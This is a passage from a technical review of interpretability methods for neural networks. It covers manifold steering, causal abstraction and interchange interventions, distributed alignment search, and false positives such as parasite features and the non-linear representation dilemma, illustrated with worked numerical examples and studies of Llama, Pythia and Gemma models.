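*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) tries to keep edits within the natural range by learning the shape of that range. A Llama model answered questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and its average activations for the seven possible answers lay in order around a loop. A straight-line edit from Monday to Thursday cuts across the loop. If the loop were a circle of radius 1 with evenly spaced days, the edit's halfway point would be only 0.22 from the centre, far from the activations for any day.

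The researchers instead fitted a smooth curve through the averages and moved the activations along it. The model's answer then shifted from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday, whereas with straight-line edits, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours. Across four tasks, edits along the curve kept the output probabilities 2.8 times closer to natural ones on average. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar advantage. Both routes end at the same real average, so the curve helps with edits that stop partway. Fitting it requires knowing how the concept's values are arranged.

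Luo and colleagues need no such knowledge. They trained a diffusion model, which learns to remove random noise, on a billion real activations. To repair an edited activation, they mix it with an equal share of noise and let the diffusion model remove the noise, which moves the activation towards the natural range. In tests on 500 sparse-autoencoder features, a language model judged that text produced with the repaired edits expressed the intended concept more strongly at the same level of fluency. In a separate sentiment test, the repair helped most when the added vector was at least as long as a typical activation. The researchers note that the noise can destroy information, and the method handles each token (a word or part of a word) separately.

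A simpler safeguard, in *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), is to cap a feature's value at the top of its natural range. The cap doesn't prevent unnatural combinations of features.

Strict limits on an edit can defeat its purpose. Suppose two concept values, a and b, are equal on every real input, and a researcher changes (a, b) from (0, 0) to (1, 0) to find out what a does alone. Moving the result to the nearest natural point, (0.5, 0.5), would make the values equal again, so the researcher could no longer isolate the effect of a. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) found a related conflict in practice in *Don't Lose Focus*. Blocking every change an edit made to a model's attention, the weighting of earlier words, largely removed the intended effect, while blocking only the damaging changes kept over 95% of it.

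### Which claims need a natural edit

Researchers disagree more about the consequences of leaving the natural range than about whether edits do so. Grant and colleagues take the stricter view that any departure could mislead unless later layers ignore it, though they expect large and varied sets of test edits to be enough for many practical projects. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers should disclose the assumptions behind activation patching (copying activations between runs), including the assumption that the model has no dormant parallel circuits. Mishra and colleagues warn that conclusions from steering may describe internal states that ordinary prompts never produce.

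These objections apply to claims about how a network normally reaches its answers. An engineer who claims only that an edit controls the output can accept a hidden pathway, as Liu and Chen point out, as long as the edit keeps working in the contexts where people will use it. Dormant changes are therefore still a problem for the engineer.

"What if" edits are harder to judge because separating concepts that always occur together necessarily pushes activations outside their natural range. The edited run shows what the network's fixed weights compute for the new combination, but it doesn't show whether that answer is right about the world, as was also true of the spur and hardening values.

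## Causal abstraction: testing whether a network computes with a given variable

An edit can stay within a network's natural range and still reveal little, because the network may not use the edited variable when it computes its answer. Reading a concept off the activations does not show that the network uses it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) studied a language model that classifies whether one sentence follows from another. Probes could detect how two matching noun phrases were related (for instance, whether one was more general than the other) at nearly every location tested. But swapping activations between runs changed the answer in the expected way at only a few of those locations.

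The test compares the network with a simple algorithm whose steps people can read. A researcher can change some of the network's activations, run the network, and translate the result into the algorithm's terms. Or she can translate the change first, make it in the algorithm, and run the algorithm. If the two results always match, the network implements the algorithm, and the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

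### Adding three numbers

Geiger and colleagues explain the test with a network that correctly adds three numbers x, y and z, each from 0 to 9. Suppose a researcher thinks that the network first computes S = x + y at some location L and then adds z. She tests this as follows:

1. She runs the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3), and gets 6.
2. She runs it on a source input, (4, 5, 6), and records the activations at L. If she is right, they stand for 9.
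3. She runs the base input again, overwrites the activations at L with the recorded ones, and lets the rest of the network compute as usual.
4. She makes the same change in the algorithm. S goes from 3 to 9 and z is still 3, so the algorithm gives 12.
5. She compares the two outputs. If the network also gives 12, the hypothesis has passed one test.

This kind of swap is called an interchange intervention. The network would instead output 6 if nothing downstream used L, 9 if L held only x, and 15 if L held the sum of all three numbers.

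Testing a single pair of inputs can be misleading. With (4, 5, 3) as the source, a location that held the sum of all three numbers would also give 12. The hypothesis predicts the output for all one million ordered pairs of the 1,000 possible inputs.

The new value for L comes from a real run, so the researcher doesn't have to choose a number, as Koh and colleagues had to with their percentile rule. Combining parts of two runs can still push activations outside their natural range, as the previous section described. The activations at L may also contain traces of z, but the hypothesis still passes if later layers don't use them.

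### Interchange intervention accuracy

Trained networks rarely match an algorithm on every pair, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of tested swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

A network can have perfect ordinary accuracy and still fail some swaps. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, give an example that computes "x₁ and x₂" for inputs of 0 or 1. It has two activations:

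h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂

h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1, which is correct for all four inputs. The hypothesis is that h₁ stands for x₁ and h₂ for x₂. Copying h₁ from the input (1, 0) into a run on (0, 1) should therefore give "1 and 1", which is true. But the network computes 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95 and outputs "false". Six of the 32 possible swaps fail this way, so the accuracy is 81.25%.

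That figure is less impressive than it looks, because only eight of the 32 swaps should change the answer, so a location the network didn't use would still score 75%. The network gets four of those eight right. In their study of sentence pairs, Geiger and colleagues called swaps that should change the answer "impactful" and counted them separately.

*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) reports an audit of 50 trained networks that classify images of digits. A network's accuracy on new images of the usual kind did not show whether it used the digits' shape, as intended. The intended algorithm mispredicted the results of 52% of the interventions that changed at most two variables, including swaps inside the network and edits to the image.

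### Exact and approximate abstraction

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, write the exact condition, in slightly simplified notation, as

τ(Nᵢ) = A_ω(i)

Here i is an intervention on the network, and Nᵢ is the full set of values that the network's variables take under it. The function τ maps those values to values of the algorithm's variables. The function ω maps i to the matching intervention on the algorithm, and A_ω(i) is the full set of values that the algorithm's variables take under that intervention. The equation must hold for every i for which ω is defined.

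The condition builds on a 2017 definition by Paul Rubenstein and colleagues. In 2019, Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern defined constructive abstraction, which adds the requirement that each variable of the algorithm must correspond to a group of variables in the detailed model, with no overlap between groups. Some of the detailed model's variables may belong to no group, in which case they have no counterpart in the algorithm.

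Approximate abstraction replaces the equation with a score. Beckers, Halpern and Frederick Eberhardt used the largest gap between the two sides over all interventions as the score. Geiger and colleagues let the researcher choose a measure of similarity, a probability distribution over interventions, and a summary such as the average. Interchange intervention accuracy is the special case that scores a swap 1 if the outputs match and 0 if they don't, then takes the average. The choice of summary matters because the "and" network scores 81.25% on average but 0% in the worst case.

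A claim of causal abstraction holds only for a specified set of interventions. With interchange interventions, ω covers only values that some input produces. In one of Geiger and colleagues' examples, a network receives four shapes and answers whether the first pair and the last pair are both equal or both unequal. With three possible shapes there are 81 inputs, 6,561 ways to combine a base with one source, and 531,441 ways to combine a base with two. Even if the network passes all of these tests, they don't show what adding a steering vector would do, because that usually creates values that no input produces.

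### Distributed alignment search

A variable need not occupy its own neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with another network for "x₁ and x₂". Its activations are the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8, which is again correct for all four inputs. Copying h₁ from (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1) should give "true", but the network computes 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54 and outputs "false". A researcher who swapped single neurons would conclude that the network does not represent its two inputs separately.

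If she first rotates the activations back by 20 degrees, the new coordinates are x₁ and x₂. She swaps the first coordinate, which turns (0, 1) into (1, 1), and rotates the result forward. The activations are now 0.60 and 1.28, which add up to 1.88, so the network answers "true". The real input (1, 1) produces the same activations, whereas no input produces the ones from the single-neuron swap.

Distributed alignment search finds such a rotation by training. With a single source input, the swap is

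h′ = R⁻¹(P₀Rh_b + P₁Rh_s)

The vectors h_b and h_s are the activations at one location for the base and the source, and R is the rotation. P₁ keeps the k rotated coordinates that should carry the variable and sets the rest to zero, while P₀ does the opposite. R⁻¹ rotates the combined vector back, and the network continues from the result, h′. Training adjusts R, but not the network's weights, to make the network's output after each swap match the algorithm's prediction. The rotation and the choice of coordinates form an alignment map, which specifies the part of the activations that stands for each variable.

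Geiger and colleagues trained a network to compare two pairs and found a rotation with an accuracy of 100%. They also reached 100% with a language model that judged whether one word's meaning entails another's, as "dog" entails "mammal". But the part of the activations they had found for "entails" consisted of two smaller parts, one for each word. Swapping both words also swaps the relation between them, so the hypothesis passed the test although the model had only stored the words there. The addition test has the same weakness, because the swap would still give 12 if L held x and y separately. To rule this out, researchers have to check whether they can swap x at L without swapping y. In the task with two pairs, no such split was possible, which is better evidence that the network had computed whether the items matched.

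The size of the swapped part, k, also matters. Researchers originally had to choose k by hand, and *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a version of the method that learns it. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes using that version to look for the carried digit in written addition. The learned part took up about half of the 4,096 dimensions. A swap that large may move much more than the carried digit, so even a high accuracy would be weak evidence of where the model stores that digit.

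### Building the correspondence in

Interchange intervention training changes the network instead of searching for an alignment. Developers choose in advance which activations should stand for which variable. They then perform swaps during training and adjust the weights to reduce

Σ Loss(algorithm's output after the swap, network's output after the swap)

where the sum runs over pairs of base and source inputs. If this loss reaches zero for all pairs, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network on those inputs. The loss does not have to reach zero for every output to match. After a single training step on one failed swap, the first "and" network above passed all 32 swaps, although some loss remained.

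Geiger and colleagues tested the method on three larger tasks. In one, the input is a grid of four handwritten digits, and the top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer. They trained the network to recognise each digit separately and then select one. On all three tasks, the method did better than adding training examples or training the network to predict the intermediate values as an extra task.

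As with Espinosa Zarlenga's loss on edited concepts, a high accuracy after such training does not show that the variable was there before.

### How Llama adds months

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) used distributed alignment search on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model that nobody had trained to match an algorithm. They asked it questions such as "what month is six months after August?", similar questions about weekdays and hours, and ordinary sums of two numbers up to 100. When the number added was no larger than the length of the cycle, the model answered 82% of the month questions, 92% of the weekday questions and 97% of the hour questions correctly.

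Llama represents months in a circle, so one might expect it to add months by moving around the circle. It could instead add 6 and 8 to get 14, then convert 14 to February.

For each task, the researchers looked for the parts of the activations that carried the starting month (or day or hour), the number to add, and the answer. Each part had only 8 or 16 dimensions. If a part carries the starting month, swapping it from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should produce December. Just before the neurons of layer 18, swaps of the starting value and of the number to add worked more than 95% of the time on the three calendar tasks. Just after those neurons, the accuracy of starting-month swaps fell by about 80 percentage points, while swaps of the answer had begun to work. The model therefore seems to combine the two values in those neurons.

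These results fit both explanations, so the researchers swapped activations between tasks. When they copied the part of the activations that carries the answer from "6 + 8 =" into a month question, the model tended to answer February. Such swaps produced the predicted answer at least 40% of the time in every calendar task. For months, they did so about as often as the model normally answers correctly. When the researchers copied from "six months after August" into a sum, the model tended to answer 14. Swaps into sums never produced a month, and they produced the predicted number in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114.

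The swaps into sums are the strongest evidence against movement around the circle. A model that moved around the circle would not need separate representations for totals of 3 and 15, since both mean March, but the two totals led to different numbers when copied into a sum. The researchers trained each alignment on a single task, so training did not reward swaps between tasks. When the model gave the wrong month, as with "twenty months after October", the swap still revealed the correct total in 63% of cases, so the model had often added correctly but failed to convert the total to a month.

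Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on sums from 95% to 24%, while setting all the layer's other neurons to zero left it at 86%. They studied only one model and only questions that require counting forwards, and they do not explain how the model converts 14 to February. Many swaps between tasks failed, so addition followed by conversion may be only part of what the model does.

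### Finding the inputs on which an abstraction holds

An accuracy of 78% could mean that an algorithm describes the network fairly well on all inputs, or very well on some and badly on others. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) developed a way to distinguish these cases in *Bucketing the Good Apples*. They keep only inputs that the network answers correctly and link two inputs if swaps in both directions give the predicted output. They then search for large groups in which at least 98% of the pairs are linked. Finally, they train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to, to check that the groups are not an accident of the sample.

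Li and colleagues first tried this on a small language model trained to compute "(A and B) or C", where A, B and C are each true half the time. At one location, the hypothesis that the activations held the final answer had an accuracy of about 78%. The method split the inputs into those where "A and B" is false and those where it is true. When "A and B" is false, the final answer is C, so a location that holds only C passes the test on those inputs. If the three values are independent, such a location would score about 81% on random pairs, close to the observed figure. They then added "A and B" to the algorithm as a separate variable, repeated the procedure and recovered the model's steps.

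Their test of Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, another small language model, examined how it looks things up in a list. The prompt contained ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question such as "Who filled a cup?" The hypothesis was that the model finds the position of the right statement and uses that position to retrieve the name. Only 24% of input pairs were linked, but the hypothesis worked well when the right statement was one of the first three or the last. When a simple rule based on those positions selected new inputs, 90% of swaps succeeded. Selecting them with a classifier that used the model's internal features raised this to 98%.

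In a third test, the researchers tried to isolate the language spoken in a city from other facts that Llama-3.1-8B represents about it. Accuracy was only 14.3% overall, but about 98% among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones. These two figures mean little, because swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should change nothing, so a swap with no effect would pass. The logic task has the same problem on inputs where "A and B" is true, since the answer is always "true". The result for lists is more informative because the selected inputs include different positions, so many of the swaps should change the answer.

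### What a pass licenses

Passing the test supports a claim about the tested inputs, the tested swaps and the chosen class of alignment maps. In this way, a causal abstraction resembles Hurwicz's structural relations, which hold only relative to a stated set of changes.

If researchers tested the list hypothesis only on short lists, they might never see it fail for statements in the middle. They also learn little about swapping two variables at once if they swap only one at a time. The accuracy depends only on the final output, and *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out that it doesn't measure the algorithm's other variables or the links between them. Two algorithms that give the same outputs under the tested swaps get the same score, even if their steps differ.

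Whether a network passes the test can depend on which alignment maps are allowed. The network with the 20-degree rotation fails if each variable must occupy its own neuron and passes if rotations are allowed. Allowing rotations is reasonable here, because the next layer can easily read a rotated variable. But allowing more maps also gives the search more ways to produce the right outputs, and some maps pass for the wrong reason, for instance through the spurious pathways that *Parasite Features* (2026) examines.

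## False positives in causal abstraction tests

Some alignment maps pass the interchange test even though the network never uses the algorithm's variable. The map may do part of the computation itself, or the edit may produce the expected output through a pathway that the network does not use in unedited runs.

### Maps that can fit any algorithm

Distributed alignment search usually considers only rotations of the activations. The definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible map, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this freedom makes the test empty. If a network solves a task, then any algorithm that solves the same task passes the interchange test on it under some map. The proof needs five assumptions:

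- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts and digital images can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some activations that lead to it.
- The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network answers every unedited input correctly.

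The map in the proof works like a lookup table. In the earlier example, the network adds x, y and z, and the hypothesis is that it first computes S = x + y. We can number the 1,000 inputs by their digits, so that (1, 2, 3) is input 123. The map translates each input's activations into a pair that contains the input's number twice, so the activations for input 123 become (123, 123). The first entry is supposed to represent S, which is allowed because S can be calculated from the input's number.

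Swapping the first entry from a run on (4, 5, 0) into a run on (1, 2, 3) gives (450, 123), a pair that no input produces, so the map may translate it back into any activations. The algorithm predicts 9 + 3 = 12, so the map translates the pair into activations that make the network output 12. Doing the same for the other mismatched pairs, with different activations each time so that the map stays reversible, makes every swap give the predicted answer.

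An alternative algorithm might add y and z first. It predicts 1 + 5 = 6 for the same swap, so a map that supports it translates (450, 123) into activations that make the network output 6. The network is the same for both maps, which differ only in their table entries.

The proof treats activations as real numbers with unlimited precision, so there are always enough of them for the table. Computers round numbers, so the theorem applies to an idealised network. The theorem also doesn't establish whether anyone could find such a map by training.

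### Perfect scores on untrained language models

Sutter and colleagues therefore trained small reversible neural networks as flexible maps. In one task, a sentence introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and ends with "Kristi gave it to". The next word should be "Juana". The algorithm's only variable records whether the giver was named first or second, and the algorithm outputs the other name.

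The experiments used four Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two larger models learn this task. With a flexible map, swaps gave the predicted answer 100% of the time in all four models when their weights were still random. The two smaller models could also be aligned after full training, though less well. The theorem doesn't cover models that fail the task, so the evidence for these results is only experimental.

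A model with random weights cannot identify who should receive the mango, but its activations still differ from one sentence to the next. The map can compute the giver's position from those differences and store it in the part that gets swapped. It can then translate the edited result into activations that make the remaining random layers favour the right name. In that case the map has learned the task, and the model only passes information along. The training record is consistent with this explanation. For the smallest random model, the map's error stayed flat for about 2,000 steps and then dropped suddenly, as sometimes happens when a network learns a task.

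Sutter and colleagues also tested networks whose method was known. The formulas "(a and b) or (b and c)" and "b and (a or c)" always give the same answer but have different intermediate values. They used interchange intervention training to make a small network compute the intermediate values of the first formula. That formula scored almost 100% with rotations and the other about 75%, but the difference nearly vanished with flexible maps. When they trained a network on the second formula instead, that formula scored higher with rotations, but both formulas scored perfectly with flexible maps.

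Flexible maps sometimes failed. In a task of judging whether pairs of inputs matched, an algorithm that copies one whole input into its variable stayed near 50% with every map. Further tests suggested that the maps were too small, because the network's activations identified that input. The researchers also found no good map for one of five further versions of the largest language model, which they attributed to poor training of the map.

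### How complex a map may be

Allowing only rotations avoids the lookup table, but it assumes that networks store variables along straight directions, and there is evidence that they store some information in other ways. A test limited to rotations may therefore miss variables that the network uses, but allowing more flexible maps may lead researchers to find variables that it doesn't use. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and they know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

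Researchers have had the same argument about probes, because a powerful probe may learn to compute a concept from the activations instead of finding it there. None of the proposed remedies, which include measuring how much a probe can memorise and reporting accuracy at several levels of probe complexity, has settled the argument.

One result favours rotations. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the names task after about 3,000 training steps. The most flexible map scored close to 100% before and throughout training, whereas the rotations' score rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to see this as support for straight directions, but say they cannot justify the intuition formally. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may have done some of the task too.

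### The subspace illusion

In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described a false positive that needs only a rotation. *Parasite Features* explains it using two directions. One separates the inputs but has no effect on the output. Activations along the other are the same for all real inputs, but changing them would change the output.

Suppose activation h₁ is 1 for inputs of class A and −1 for class B, but later layers ignore it. Activation h₂ is 0 on every real input, but a positive value would make the network answer A. The network gets its usual answer from other activations. Swapping either h₁ or h₂ alone between two runs has no effect, because h₂ is 0 in both runs and later layers ignore h₁.

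A researcher could instead rotate the axes by 45 degrees and swap only the coordinate along the diagonal. The A pattern is (1, 0) and the B pattern is (−1, 0), so they differ by (2, 0), and the part of that difference along the diagonal is (1, 1). Replacing B's diagonal coordinate with A's therefore changes the B pattern to (0, 1), and the network outputs A. The researcher might conclude that the diagonal encodes the class, although the edit has only activated a pathway that is inactive for both original patterns.

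Makelov and colleagues considered such an explanation unfaithful because it relies on the network's null space, the directions that later layers ignore. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that relying on the null space is not necessarily a fault, since a variable the network uses can lie partly within it. For example, suppose the network encodes the class in both activations, so that A is (1, 1) and B is (−1, −1), but later layers use only h₂. Swapping along the diagonal turns the B pattern into the A pattern. Half of the change is in h₁, which later layers ignore, but the network still uses the variable.

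Swapping only h₂ distinguishes these two examples because it still changes the answer in the second network but has no effect in the first, where h₂ never carried the class. An edit gives a false positive when the part of it that affects the output doesn't carry that information on real inputs.

### Parasite features

The steering direction can be active rather than dormant. A parasite feature combines a direction that only detects something with a steering direction that the network regularly uses for something else.

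*Parasite Features* introduces the idea with a thought experiment about a language model that correctly writes "is" after singular subjects and "are" after plural ones. A copy of the model has one extra neuron, g, which is −1 if the subject is masculine and 1 if it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the copy behaves the same as the original on every input. The thought experiment then considers the false hypothesis that the subject's gender determines the verb's number, with "is" for masculine subjects and "are" for feminine ones.

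Let n be the activation that controls the verb. It is −0.5 for singular subjects and 0.5 for plural ones, and the model writes "are" when n is positive. "The man" then gives (g, n) = (−1, −0.5), and "the woman" gives (1, −0.5). A researcher again swaps the coordinate along the diagonal. Copying it from "the woman" into "the man" adds (1, 1), which gives (0, 0.5), so the model writes "are". The opposite swap gives (0, −1.5), so the model writes "is". The false hypothesis predicts both answers.

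After the first swap, later layers receive n = 0.5, just as they would from a plural subject, so Liu and Chen's check for unusual activity in later layers would not detect a problem. In this case the unedited model's behaviour does reveal the mistake, because it outputs "is" after "the woman". When a false hypothesis agrees with the unedited model's answers, those answers cannot reveal the mistake.

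Real models have no added neuron, but they may have directions that play the same part. The researchers looked for them with maps that rotate the activations and then stretch two of the rotated coordinates. With any map of this kind, swapping one coordinate has the effect

h′ = h_b + (r · (h_s − h_b)) w

where h_b and h_s are again the base and source activations. The direction r reads a difference between the two runs, and the vector w determines what the edit writes. In a rotation, r and w have to be the same. Stretching allows them to differ, and it allows a small difference in what the edit reads to cause a large change in what it writes.

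A suitable stretch provably exists whenever the classes are far enough apart and compact enough. Suppose real activations lie between −2 and 2 along the steering direction, and the output changes only beyond −3 or 3. Suppose also that the two classes are at least 2 apart along the reading direction, and that members of one class differ by at most 0.2. A swap between classes must move the activations by more than 5 to take them from −2 past 3, while a swap within a class must move them by less than 1. Multiplying the difference by 3 satisfies both requirements, because swaps between classes then move the activations by at least 6 and swaps within a class move them by at most 0.6. The proof doesn't require the two directions to be related. A similar theorem holds for rotations, but under stricter conditions, because a rotation cannot amplify the difference.

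In the agreement experiment, the researchers trained maps on 400 pairs of sentences to make gender control the verb. They reported strong effects in a one-billion-parameter Pythia model and repeated the test on two other models. In Qwen2-1.5B, swaps at the best layer multiplied the odds of the intended verb form by about 17 on average, compared with about 8 for a plain rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, the factor was about 12 with either kind of map, so stretching was unnecessary there. For comparison, swapping real grammatical number in the Pythia model multiplied the odds by about 74.

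### A carried digit in addition

A researcher is unlikely to believe that gender controls verb number, but could easily believe that a model stores the carried 1 as a variable when it adds two-digit numbers. In 27 + 64 = 91, the ones digits add up to 11, so a 1 is carried to the tens column. There is no carry in 18 + 11 = 29. If Llama-3.1-8B stores the carry as a separate variable, copying that variable's value from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81.

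Rotations had failed to find such a variable, but the maps with a stretch found one, and swaps at layer 20 changed the tens digit as predicted. *Parasite Features* then reports three checks that suggest the model does not use what these maps found.

First, they trained maps to make the same carry signal raise or lower the answer by amounts other than 10. For every amount from 1 to 9, the swaps worked at least 96.6% of the time. Carrying a digit doesn't raise a sum by 7, so success with 10 is little evidence for the carry hypothesis.

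The researchers next removed the two-dimensional part of the activations that the map used. Accuracy on ordinary sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random parts of the same size left it at 99.12% on average. Since 45 of the 100 possible pairs of final digits produce a carry, removing the model's only record of the carry should have spoiled many more sums. The researchers caution that language models can compensate for missing parts, so a small drop does not prove that the part was unused.

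They also moved activations to points across this two-dimensional plane and recorded how the answer changed. Real sums with and without a carry differed along one diagonal, while the answer changed along the other. All the real sums lay in a middle region where the answer stayed the same. For real subject–verb agreement, by contrast, singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs. This check shows whether real inputs differ in the direction that changes the output.

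These results do not rule out a carry variable in Llama, because the model might store it in a form that such maps cannot find. The definition of a parasite feature is also imprecise. It requires the two directions to be causally independent in the model, a term the researchers leave informal because they find it hard to define for a deep network. It is easy to argue that gender and verb number are independent, but harder to argue this for two directions that are both involved in addition.

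### Several explanations for one network

Even without a faulty map, passing the test may not single out one explanation. In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues searched exhaustively through possible explanations of very small networks and found that several incompatible algorithms could fit the same network, and that one algorithm could fit different parts of it. For example, "(a and b) or (b and c)" and "b and (a or c)" describe different steps, but both fitted the same network under flexible maps. Two algorithms that both pass do not always conflict, since one may be a less detailed version of the other.

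*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares false positives in interpretability with a well-known neuroscience experiment. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many locations without correcting for chance findings.

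BERT, a language model, gave a similar result when its weights were random and its input was 300 sentences from film reviews. Several of the main directions in its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance. Random weights still turn different words into different activations, so a probe can pick up the words that reviewers use when they like a film.

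Correcting for chance findings would have been enough to remove the false positives in the dead salmon brain-scan study. Méloux and colleagues think it is not enough for neural networks, because many questions about them are not identifiable, meaning that different answers can lead to the same observations. Large networks often contain several routes that can each produce the same behaviour, so the observations may fit several explanations equally well. When they do, more data of the same kind cannot settle which is right.

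Méloux and colleagues recommend at least repeating each analysis on a copy of the network with random weights, though they call this a very low bar. For probes, this comparison removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller. It would also have caught the flexible maps in the names task, which scored as well on random models as on trained ones. It would probably not catch the parasite feature in the addition task, because a random network cannot add and there is no reason to expect it to contain a direction that shifts sums by 10. A better check for that feature is to test a false hypothesis about the same trained network, such as the one in which a carry adds 7.

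### Guarantees for a score

A separate problem is that researchers estimate interchange accuracy from a limited number of swaps. Asiaee treats the score as the average over a stated distribution of inputs and swaps, and calculates how far the estimate could be from it. If a researcher fixes the number of swaps n in advance, then with probability at least 1 − δ the error is no larger than

√(log(2/δ) / 2n)

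With 1,000 swaps and 95% confidence, the margin of error is 4.3 percentage points, so an observed accuracy of 90% is compatible with a true value from about 86% to 94%.

This formula fails if the researcher keeps checking the score and stops when it looks good. Asiaee provides wider intervals that remain valid whenever the researcher stops. Researchers can also test suspected weak points more often, as long as they weight those results so that the average still describes the original distribution. A more efficient version of the intervals becomes narrower when the results vary little. In one comparison, two ways of simplifying a network differed by 3.3 points. The basic interval had a margin of 6.7 points, too wide to distinguish them, but the efficient interval could distinguish them with a margin of 1.6 points.

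In the experiments, the score also depended heavily on the choice of swaps. Asiaee took a network that recognises handwritten digits and removed half of the 512 units in one layer, keeping those whose activations varied most. The smaller network agreed with the original 99.0% of the time when each remaining unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 68.9% of the time when the chance was 50%.

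Asiaee notes that such guarantees cover the estimate of a score, but not whether the explanation captures the right causal structure. A parasite feature that works on 97% of swaps would get a certificate as easily as a real variable.

Pearl's hierarchy of causal questions helps explain the gap. The lowest level concerns what occurs together, the next what happens under an intervention, and the highest what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence from one level does not in general answer questions at a higher one. A probe provides evidence only at the lowest level. A swap is an intervention, and because researchers can rerun a network on the same input, it can also show what the network would have output in that case with other activations. But these results concern the overwritten activations, which may not be the network's own variable for the carry.

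### Whether the map works on new inputs

Defenders of causal abstraction can reply that a lookup table is an extreme case of overfitting. Building one requires knowing how the network responds to every input and every swap. The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, and gives no reason to expect that a map trained on some inputs will work on others. A map that does work on new inputs is more likely to reflect something in the network.

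Sutter and colleagues accept much of this argument and provide the best evidence for it. Their main experiment used new test sentences that reused names from training. When they used entirely different names for training and testing, the flexible map failed on the 410-million-parameter model with random weights. On the trained model it still scored 100%, and rotations did reasonably well. The stricter test thus separated a model that can do the task from one that cannot, while limiting only the size of the map.

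Testing on new inputs does not always expose a false positive. New sentences with familiar names did not expose the map that had learned to solve the task itself, and nobody can be sure in advance which kind of new input will. The evidence so far also comes from only one task and one model size. Feucht and colleagues' swaps between calendar questions and ordinary sums are a more demanding version of this test, because a lookup table fitted to one task has no entries for the other.

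Testing on new inputs is a weaker defence against parasite features, because both of their directions belong to the trained network and can work just as well on inputs that were not used to train the map. In another experiment from *Parasite Features*, Llama judged the sentiment of sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding". The researchers trained a map to make the topic, food or entertainment, control the judgement, then tested it with nouns and adjectives that had not appeared in training. The adjectives, which should determine the sentiment, were equally positive or equally negative in the two sentences in each swap. Swapping the topic still made the intended judgement about 37 times more likely relative to the other one.

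## Thorough and selective edits in language models

Alignment maps are trained against an algorithm's predictions, but most people who edit a language model start with only a concept, such as positive sentiment, and two sets of texts, one with the concept and one without. They use the activations from these texts to find a direction, then change the activations along it. Whether this edits the concept depends on how fully the concept changes inside the network and how much else changes with it.

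### Ways to edit along a direction

A linear probe computes a score r · h + b from a layer's activations h and predicts that the concept is present if the score is positive. High accuracy suggests that the layer contains information about the concept, but a probe can also be accurate because it has memorised each word's label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a check called a control task, in which each word gets a random label. If a probe learns the random labels about as well as the real ones, its accuracy on the real labels is weak evidence about the network.

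Erasure removes the direction that a probe uses. If r has length 1, the edit is

h′ = h − (r · h) r

Removing the direction a linear probe reads makes that probe give every input the same score. A new probe may still find the concept along another direction, so iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a series of probes and removes each one's direction before training the next. If the network performs worse afterwards, it probably used some of what the edit removed.

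Steering instead adds a vector to the activation h, giving h′ = h + αv, where α sets the strength. The vector v is often the difference between mean activations on texts with and without the concept. It can also be a sparse autoencoder's decoder direction for one feature.

### Why a good probe may steer badly

Suppose a layer has two activations, h₁ = s + f and h₂ = f, where s is the sentiment of a text and f is its formality. The probe h₁ − h₂ gives the sentiment without error, and h₂ has a weight in it only to cancel out formality. If two texts differ by 1 in sentiment and have the same formality, their activations differ by (1, 0). Adding (0.5, −0.5), which lies along the probe's direction, also raises the probe's score by 1, but it lowers h₂ by 0.5, so later layers receive the activations of a less formal text.

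A probe's direction can also have little useful effect on the output. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, 50 questions about invented things, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?", and 50 about real ones. From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated the two sets perfectly, yet the model made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things.

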